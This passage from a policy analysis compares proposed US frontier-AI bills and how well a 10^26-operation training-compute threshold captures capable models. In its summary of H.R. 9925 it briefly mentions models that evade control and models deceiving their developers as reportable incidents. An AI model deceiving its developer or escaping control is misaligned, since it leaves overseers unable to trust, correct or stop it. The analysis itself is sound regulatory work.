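S. 5616 set a fine of up to $1 million a day for most violations, while S. 2938 makes that amount the minimum. Commerce could therefore have fined a small developer less than $1 million a day, which the Energy Department's program would not allow, but it could not have fined the largest companies more. The more serious deterrent in S. 5616 was a prison sentence of up to 10 years for anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model. S. 5616 also authorized $50 million for the office, whereas S. 2938 provides no money.

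### Blackburn's copy of the Energy Department program

Blackburn outlined her package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in December 2025. It includes proposals on child safety, copyright, online platforms and data centers. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Sen. Blackburn) summarizes an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" at the Energy Department, with the same name and main duties for developers as the program in S. 2938. The summary does not give a numerical compute threshold.

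The same threshold appears in the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a draft from March 2026. Title VI copies the operative parts of S. 2938 almost entirely, including the definition of a developer, the duties, the ban on release, the minimum fine, the nationalization clause, and the program's deadlines and seven-year life. It also has the same gaps, such as the lack of a deadline for finishing a test and of security rules for the weights. It omits S. 2938's statement of purpose, but this changes little in practice.

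The rest of the package matters more than any difference in Title VI itself. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, states that the March draft would take effect 180 days after enactment unless a provision says otherwise. This delay partly solves a problem in S. 2938, which might require developers to join a program before it exists. Under the March draft, the department's program should have been running for 90 days by the time developers' duties began. But the department's 90-day deadline would pass before the law took effect, unless the deadline counts as one of the exceptions.

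Title VII of the March draft would also let individuals, states and the federal government sue AI developers, whatever the amount of training compute, for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings or unreasonably dangerous products. A product that breaks an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. If a court treated Title VI as a safety law, a company that released a model without joining the Energy Department program could face both the daily fine and a much weaker position in court. Joining would give it only limited protection, because the draft lets a court take compliance into account but still find the product defective.

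Blackburn's approach to frontier developers also changed between December and March. The December outline had a separate section that would have required large developers to adopt protocols against catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, and would have overridden state laws on the subject. These developers would have had two federal overseers, because the Energy Department would have tested their models. The outline also proposed a new institute in the Commerce Department for unclassified evaluations, and annual progress reports from companies pursuing artificial general intelligence.

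The March draft's table of contents lists nothing like the section on protocols or the annual progress reports, and it replaces the proposed institute with the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Energy Department program was therefore the main part of the December plan for frontier models that Blackburn kept. In a package whose full title includes the aim of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos," she kept the most demanding federal duty and dropped a lighter one that resembled state laws.

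### H.R. 8094 and public disclosure

Under the House bills, developers would instead mostly keep their models and publish information about them. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on March 26, 2026. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to write disclosure rules for foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks.

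Training compute is one of four separate triggers. A company would be covered if it provided a foundation model, or services from one, and the model met any of these tests:

- it performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to areas such as security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights
- it has more than 10 million monthly users in total
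- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training took more than 10^26 operations

A chatbot with 12 million users would therefore qualify even if its training took only a hundredth of the threshold, as would a little-used model trained above the threshold. The choice of 10^26 matters less than in S. 2938, which does not cover a model just below that number. But companies have less certainty about whether they are covered, because the first test contains no number. The similar capability test in the Biden order raised the same difficulty. H.R. 8094 addresses the uncertainty by requiring the FTC to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it is covered before taking enforcement action.

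The bill also specifies that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. By contrast, S. 2938 refers only to how a system "was trained."

Covered companies would have to describe where their training data came from, how they collected it, what the model is for and what its known limitations are. They would also report how much computing power they used to train and run the model, and how it performed on standard tests. The FTC's rules would have to address performance on risky subjects, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, elections, hiring and medical questions. Companies would publish some of this information and give the rest only to the FTC. They could satisfy some or all of the rules with a system card or model card, which many developers already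 publish with a new model.

H.R. 8094 would let companies redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, but it does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction. A developer that considers its mix of training data commercially valuable might therefore object to the bill more than its reputation as a modest transparency bill suggests, although the bill calls only for summaries and broad descriptions of the data.

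"Fully open-source" models are exempt, but the bill does not define the term. Developers often publish a model's weights while keeping the training data and code private, and many people call such a model open source. The word "fully" suggests that publishing the weights alone would not be enough. The download test also supports this reading, because downloadable models usually have public weights, and the test would rarely apply if those were enough for the exemption.

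A violation would be treated as breaking an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices and would carry the existing penalties. The FTC would not test models and could not withhold permission for a release. It could take enforcement action against a company for incomplete disclosures, but the bill would not let it judge whether the model was safe enough.

### The Great American AI Act and H.R. 9925

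In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined rules for frontier models with titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The Washington Examiner called it the most serious bipartisan effort yet to advance comprehensive AI measures (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

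On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They developed it as part of the broader framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

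#### Who the tiers cover

In both versions, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Both also include company-size tests, which S. 2938 does not have. These tests changed considerably between June and July.

The June draft covered a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Those above $500 million were "large" frontier developers and had more duties. H.R. 9925 has no revenue test for basic coverage, so anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A "large" developer, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

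Suppose Larch has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million, of which $30 million came in the last calendar year. Its model is above the compute threshold, but under the June draft it would have no duties as a frontier developer because it earned less than $50 million that year. Under H.R. 9925 it would be a large developer. Spending is probably the better guide to the scale of a company's training, since an AI company can spend investors' money for years before it sells much. But H.R. 9925 also requires revenue, so if Larch had earned only $40 million over the three years, it would stay in the lowest tier even with $20 billion in spending.

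#### Reports, audits and verification

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

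Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights, a loss of control or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology-policy think tank. The draft also counted any failure of a model's safeguards as an incident, which could have required a report for every successful jailbreak, but H.R. 9925 removed that item.

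Large developers would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, and regularly send the government summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration with the Commerce Department. Under S. 2938, by contrast, the Energy Department would have to find out for itself who was training a model.

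An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was adequate, so H.R. 9925 adds a second check for very large developers. An "independent verification organization" licensed by the government would assess at least every six months whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The June draft had required licensed organizations to do both checks for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum described independent verification as a possible middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing them.

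The standard for "adequate" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no accepted method for weighing, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. Each organization would propose its own methods when applying for a license, and Commerce would have to approve them. Two organizations could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and developers would have a reason to choose the more lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by putting an organization's license at risk if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

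If the organization found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about it. The organization would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill would fine a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but it does not list rejecting a recommendation among the violations. As under S. 2938, a developer could get a bad report and still keep its model on the market, but this bill would require it to publish a redacted version of the report.

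These arrangements also avoid some of the security problems in S. 2938. Much of the sensitive material would go to private reviewers, and developers could set security rules for them. For the annual audits, developers could require reviewers to examine documents only on the company's premises. Assessment reports that reached the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The government could still ask for unredacted reports and supporting materials, but the bill does not provide for a federal collection of model weights.

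#### Emergency orders

H.R. 9925 would go beyond disclosure and audits by letting the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A licensed organization that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The June draft's table of contents lists no power to suspend or restrict models.

According to *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The penalty would be up to $10 million a day for each violation of an order, and a willful violation would be a crime.

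S. 5616 would have allowed the government to prohibit a deployment after a review. An emergency order could be issued at any time and cover a model that a company was still training or using only internally. The order would be temporary, however, and the required finding would be harder to make, at least if "imminent" has its usual meaning. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." A risk can be present long before any harm is near, so the Secretary could argue that this definition requires less urgency than the word "imminent" suggests.

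H.R. 9925 treats making a model available for others to copy as deployment, and an order would normally extend to modified versions. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently could keep using them.

#### Preemption

The June draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but let them regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to most affect frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose requirements the draft closely followed. It also warned that development and use would be hard to separate, for instance if a state's chatbot law required a company to change how it trains its model.

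H.R. 9925 instead preempts state law by subject. According to Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate those who deploy or use AI. The office does not mention a three-year limit in its summary. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, though a state could argue that obligations it had already enacted were not "new."

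### The bills compared

Of the proposals in the table, only S. 2938 was introduced as a bill in 2025. S. 5616 had lapsed by then, and the others with a stated threshold date from 2026. Title VI of Blackburn's March 2026 draft shares a row with S. 2938 because its terms are the same.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Agency | Penalty | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations, with conditions on purpose and US access | Self-run evaluation; possible 90-day review and prohibition | Commerce | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | Covered |
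| S. 2938 (2025) and Blackburn's Title VI (2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Participation in government testing; materials on request | Energy | At least $1 million a day | Covered |
| H.R. 8094 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations, risky capabilities, or more than 10 million monthly users or downloads | Disclosure to the public and the FTC | FTC | Existing penalties for breaking FTC rules | "Fully open-source" models exempt |
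| H.R. 9925 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties based on revenue and spending | Transparency and incident reports; audits for larger developers; compliance with emergency orders | Commerce | Generally up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million for violating an emergency order | Covered; publishing weights counts as deployment |

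## Which models does a 10^26 threshold catch, and which does it miss?

Few developers publish how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders must estimate which models exceed 10^26. Probably only a handful did by mid-2025, and most of the best models of the previous two years probably fell below the threshold. Several kinds of computing could push a model over it, but the bills treat them differently or don't address them.

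### Models above the threshold

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, published a list in 2025 of 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines some of its estimates from that list and from later publications.

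| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Not graded |
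| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | Not graded |

When a developer publishes the size of its model and dataset, Epoch AI can calculate training compute directly. Otherwise it estimates compute from the hardware and training time, or from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked the last method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large would be enough to raise GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold. Epoch AI's later work also suggests a higher figure. In September 2025 it expected that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.

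Claude Opus 4 may or may not exceed the threshold, since Epoch AI thought that Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train it. The Energy Department would face the same uncertainty under S. 2938, because developers would not have to report their totals. The department could ask for them, but only a covered developer would have to answer. A company whose counting method put its model below 10^26 could decline, and the department would then have to show that the count was wrong without having seen the records.

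Epoch AI's 2025 list does not cover the closed frontier models of 2026, and only informal guesses exist for those. In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though larger ones have probably taken place since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's size to about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, or 40 times the threshold. This extrapolation suggests that the largest models of 2026 are now far above the threshold.

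The number of covered models could therefore rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. By 2030, it projected 235, with 61 in the slow scenario and 528 in the fast one. The middle projection implies about 68 new models a year over those three years, so the Energy Department would receive more than one a week.

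These projections leave out some models that S. 2938 might cover. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that meet its criteria for being notable, and it counts each large training run once. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under S. 2938, each substantially modified version of a covered model could need its own evaluation. The projections may also be too high, because Epoch AI made them in May 2025, before it became clear that some developers were getting better results without larger training runs.

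### Strong models below the threshold

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute. Three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold. If S. 2938 had been in force throughout that period, developers could have released most state-of-the-art models without an Energy Department evaluation.

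GPT-5 is an example of a newer model that improved on earlier ones with less training compute. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on the training that came after it. Around September 2024, they found better ways to use that later training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. It argues that OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too much time and experimentation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the total training compute for either model, so GPT-5 may still have exceeded 10^26.

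Grok 4 probably also used more compute than GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Grok 4 scored 147.4, with an uncertainty range of 144.6 to just under 150. A regulator who used compute to rank the two models' capabilities would probably have put them in the wrong order.

A smaller model can also be better than a larger one at a specific skill. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the popular name for an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI put the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks, so the smaller model might have deserved at least as much scrutiny.

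Recent open models can fall much further below the line. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. Rearranging the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives the number of training tokens it would need to reach the threshold:

D ≈ 10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens

Mistral's model would reach the 10^26 threshold at 340 trillion training tokens, 17 times the 20 trillion that the fictional company Larch planned to use. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.9 × 10^24 operations. Even if Mistral then spent as much compute again on further training, the model would remain below an eighth of the threshold. Inactive parameters can store a lot of knowledge without adding to the operation count.

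The 2025 threshold also mainly covered American companies. Both models on Epoch AI's list with estimates above 10^26 came from the United States, while the highest estimate for a Chinese model was 3.6 × 10^25, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. S. 2938 would apply to foreign developers that offered a large enough model in the United States, but apparently few or none did in mid-2025.

### What "trained using" leaves unsettled

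S. 2938 covers a system that "was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, but it does not explain how to count them. This mattered less when nearly all the compute went into one pre-training run. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute on the grounds that later training usually added only about 1 percent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would use as much compute as pre-training after eight months, though Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

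#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Generating the attempts and adjusting the model both use operations, so the training-compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes those used to generate attempts.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The model then generates 80 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, at two operations per active parameter for each token, which adds 3.2 × 10^25. The developer trains the model on 10 trillion of those tokens, adding another 1.2 × 10^25. The model is covered only if the generation step counts toward the threshold, because that step raises the total from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.16 × 10^26.

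It seems better to read the bill as counting the generation step, because the developer generates the attempts only to train the model. But a developer could argue that producing text is running a model rather than training it, and the bill does not rule this out.

#### Fine-tuning another company's model

If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25, the original model is exempt, but the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. S. 2938 describes the system's training history without mentioning who trained it, so the second company would probably be covered even though it did only a seventh of the training. That company might not know it is covered, because the first company has no duty to disclose its total.

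The 2024 bill, S. 5616, named anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer, so it would have reached people who made only small adjustments. S. 2938 requires a substantial modification or some other link, such as ownership. S. 5616 was no clearer than S. 2938 about adding up two companies' computing operations.

#### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers often train a model on text written by another model. They may also use distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

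A small model's compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to train and run a larger model that generated its training data. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes another 2 × 10^25 operations if the model has a trillion active parameters. The developer then trains a small model on those tokens with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The small model's own training run is about an eighth of the threshold. Including the operations used to generate the tokens raises the total to 3.2 × 10^25, still below the threshold. Also including the large model's training raises it to 3.32 × 10^26, more than three times the threshold.

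Counting the large model's training compute toward a distilled model's total would account for the source of the smaller model's capability, but it would also cover thousands of minor models that learned partly from a frontier model's output. If that compute isn't counted, a developer could keep its largest model in-house and release only a distilled version. The department could perhaps still test the large model, since its developer might be covered while using it internally, but the small model's release would not depend on that test.

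#### Experiments, combined systems and use

The number also depends on whether a developer must include failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs when it concluded that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall if experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The words "was trained using" favor the narrower count, because an experiment usually trains a different model, which the developer then discards.

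A product may also combine several models, for instance by sending easy questions to a small one and hard questions to a large one. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool." If a program contains two models that each took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, the whole program took 1.4 × 10^26, although neither model is covered by itself.

The bill's threshold refers to how a system "was trained," and running a finished model to answer users' questions does not train it. But the bill's definition of computing power includes resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI, so someone could argue, though weakly, that answering questions also counts. A popular model would then reach the threshold through use alone. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 9.8 × 10^10 operations per token, so at 10 trillion tokens a day it would perform 10^26 operations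 in 102 days. The sponsors could remove the argument by deleting three words from the definition.

Excluding these operations also leaves a gap, because no count of training operations would reflect what a model gains by reasoning for longer when people use it.

### How algorithmic progress lowers the required compute

As researchers improve algorithms and data, developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. Estimates of the gain commonly run from about threefold to sixfold a year. Suppose that some dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with just over 10^26 operations. The compute needed to reproduce it would then fall as follows:

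| Time after first appearance | At a threefold yearly gain | At a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a developer could reproduce the capability after one year with less compute than it took to train GPT-4. At either rate, S. 2938 would require an evaluation of the first model with the capability but might not require one for later models that match it.

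The table assumes that a gain at one scale carries over to another, which is not always true. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. He gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 operations but 4 times at 10^25. If much progress is of this kind, a developer with a small budget will benefit less than the yearly averages suggest, and the lower figures in the table are dated too early. Gains can also arrive in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods gave a tenfold saving in pre-training, which is more than a year's progress at the sixfold rate.

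These trends would move a threshold in opposite directions. To keep pace with the largest training runs, if they grow fivefold a year, lawmakers would have needed to raise the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^28 by October 2026. To keep covering a fixed capability, if training efficiency triples each year, they would have needed to lower it to 3.7 × 10^24. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Congress therefore has to decide whether the threshold should cover models with the newest capabilities or every model with a known dangerous capability.

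### Changing the definition

S. 2938 would make it hard to act on that decision. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition in a rule, but it would take effect only after the Secretary submitted the rule to Congress and a joint resolution approving it became law. A joint resolution follows the same path as a bill, and the clause provides no fast-track procedure, so the Secretary would have little more power than anyone else who suggests an amendment. Writing a rule first could also make the change slower than an ordinary amendment.

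The clause usefully allows the Secretary to replace the whole definition, not just the number. For example, the Secretary could propose covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Congress would have to approve this only once, and the threshold would then adjust automatically. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI projects about 11 notable models a year at that level by 2030, a manageable number to test. But a developer could not tell whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its competitors had used, so the government would have to collect those figures and announce a numerical threshold in advance.

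Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress recommended changes to the definition, "if any," at least every two years. The recommendations had to reflect models' ability to create the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the bill addressed. S. 2938 gives no basis for a revision and no date for considering one. Under S. 5616, however, Congress would have had to pass a new law to adopt any recommendation, and frontier training compute grows about 25-fold in two years at the recent rate.

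The Great American AI Act draft would require more frequent advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to issue annual recommendations on updating key definitions, starting by January 1, 2028. The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce write rules on what makes a modification "substantial" or "material," which could settle some of the disputes over fine-tuning without new legislation. S. 2938 grants no comparable rulemaking power, although the Energy Department could issue guidance on how it interprets the law.

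Biden's executive order allowed the Commerce Secretary to replace the technical conditions directly. Keeping the decision in Congress protects companies from an agency that might extend its own reach, which is a real concern when the minimum fine is $1 million a day. But a threshold from 2023 could then remain in force for years after it no longer covers the right models. Recommendations are a modest improvement because they would give Congress a regular occasion to consider a change and some evidence for making one.

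### Compute as a first filter

A capability test would address the risk most directly. It could cover an efficient open model or a distilled one as easily as a huge one. But it happens too late to replace a compute threshold for duties that begin during training, and a developer may disagree with the government about what counts as a serious risk.

Thresholds based on user numbers measure how many people a model could affect. This makes sense for H.R. 8094, which aims to inform the public and includes a trigger of 10 million monthly users. It makes less sense for requiring an evaluation before release, because the model has no public users yet. A person could also misuse a model to make a weapon even if it had few other users.

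Revenue and spending tests mainly identify the companies that can afford to comply. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says Anthropic's framework would cover a company only if its models were very large and it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Such limits become more useful as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices fell in proportion, the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for 10^26 operations would drop to about $32 million in two years. More small developers could then cross the threshold, and S. 2938 has no size test to exempt them.

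A bill's coverage depends on whether it joins these tests with "and" or "or." Anthropic's framework uses "and," so it covers a company only if the company is large and trains a very large model. This spares small firms but leaves out dangerous models below the compute threshold. H.R. 8094 uses "or," so it covers a model with risky capabilities however few operations it took to train. Only the second approach covers the risky models that a compute threshold misses, but it brings back the uncertainty about what counts as risky.

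Lowering the compute threshold would be simpler but would also cover many ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Even that threshold would probably miss Mistral Large 4 if Mistral trained it on 20 trillion tokens.

The evidence supports using compute to decide which developers must notify the government and secure their models early. It gives much less support for using compute alone to decide which models need an evaluation before release, as S. 2938 does. The bill could keep 10^26 as an automatic trigger and also let the department require an evaluation of a model below the threshold when tests or incidents point to a serious danger. This would cover efficient models that the bill's current definition excludes, but it would need a clear standard of evidence so that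 developers below the threshold know whether they can release a model.

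## What did the sandbox and liability safe-harbor bills propose instead?

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies test AI products without following certain federal rules for up to ten years. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their products, which would give them a reason to disclose more than the law now requires. Both Republicans introduced their bills before S. 2938, Lummis by about three and a half months and Cruz by less than three weeks. Neither bill uses training compute to decide whom it covers. A third bill, the AI LEAD Act from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would instead make AI companies easier to sue.

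A fictional example shows how the bills would apply. Wren, a startup, sells doctors an assistant that suggests diagnoses and drug doses. Wren built it on the model from Larch, a developer whose training run took 1.44 × 10^26 operations.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750; U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 10, 2025. It would give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) a year to set up a regulatory sandbox, which lets approved firms test products while the government temporarily waives or modifies specified rules. The United Kingdom started one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

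Almost any business that uses AI could apply. The bill covers AI products and services and any business model or production method that relies even partly on AI, so a factory that plans its shifts with AI could qualify. An applicant must have a business incorporated or based in the United States, or plan to establish one within 180 days of signing its agreement with the government. It must also describe any criminal convictions of its senior managers and directors, though these do not automatically disqualify it.

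Companies could ask for relief from federal agencies' rules, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to write, and from guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. The bill borrows its definition of a rule from an existing law on overturning regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*, that definition excludes rules about an agency's own management and rules that apply only to particular parties, such as one approving a company's prices.

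The sandbox could not waive a statute, as both Lawfare, a legal publication, and Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* point out. An agency's rule often fills in the details of a duty that Congress created, and a company would still have to meet that duty after the agency waived the rule. The law firm Manatt, in *Testing the Future of AI*, expects that waivers could reach Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval requirements, and Steptoe thinks they could ease privacy and security rules under HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law. If Wren wanted relief from the FDA, for example, its lawyers would have to check whether each requirement came from a regulation or from the statute itself to know what a waiver would cover.

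#### Showing that benefits outweigh risks

Wren's application would have to name each rule it wanted waived and explain why. It would also have to describe the foreseeable risks, what Wren would do to reduce them, and why the benefits outweigh those that remain. The agency would then weigh the benefits against three kinds of risk:

- a health and safety risk, meaning a likely death, bodily harm or substantial adverse effect on a person's health
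- a risk of economic damage, meaning likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer"
- a risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices, as the Federal Trade Commission uses those terms

The benefits that count include greater efficiency for the applicant's own business, so the FDA could in principle treat Wren's cost savings as a reason to accept some risk to patients.

The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 63 unions, told Congress that these definitions leave out mental harm, workers' health and safety, lost wages and discrimination. It is right about wages, and even money that disappears from a customer's bank account is probably not "tangible, physical harm." The bill does not mention discrimination either. But the complaint about health seems overstated, because the definition refers to the health of "a human," which includes workers and could include mental illness.

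#### Silence, refusal and appeal

OSTP would have 14 days to send an application to every agency responsible for the rules in question. Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for one 30-day extension. An agency that refused would have to explain how a waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why it could not approve part of the request. If an agency would approve the application with better safeguards, the applicant would get 60 days to revise it, followed by an expedited review of up to 60 days.

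If an agency missed its deadline, the Director of OSTP would have to presume that it did not object and "may proceed with the application." *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes this as granting waivers automatically. The text is somewhat weaker, because "may" leaves the Director a choice and a waiver takes effect only after the applicant signs an agreement with both the Director and the head of the agency. The bill does not specify what happens if an agency head who never answered also declines to sign. Still, the presumption favors the applicant, so an understaffed agency could lose most of its influence by being slow. Under S. 2938, delay might instead hurt the developer, who may have to wait for the Energy Department to finish testing.

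A company could appeal a refusal to the Director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" and could then approve the waiver. The White House science office (OSTP) could therefore overrule the FDA on a medical product. The Director could also apply for waivers on OSTP's own initiative to advance the use of AI. If an agency refused, the Director would write a statement in reply and then rule on OSTP's own application. Once such a waiver was granted, any company could apply to use it, so it might almost suspend the rule for a whole industry.

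For Wren, an approval that ran to every standard deadline would take 14 + 90 + 45 = 149 days, with the last 45 for OSTP to supply the written agreement. If the FDA took an extension and refused, and Wren appealed the same day and won, the process would take 14 + 120 + 60 + 45 = 239 days, or about eight months.

#### Length of waivers and remaining liability

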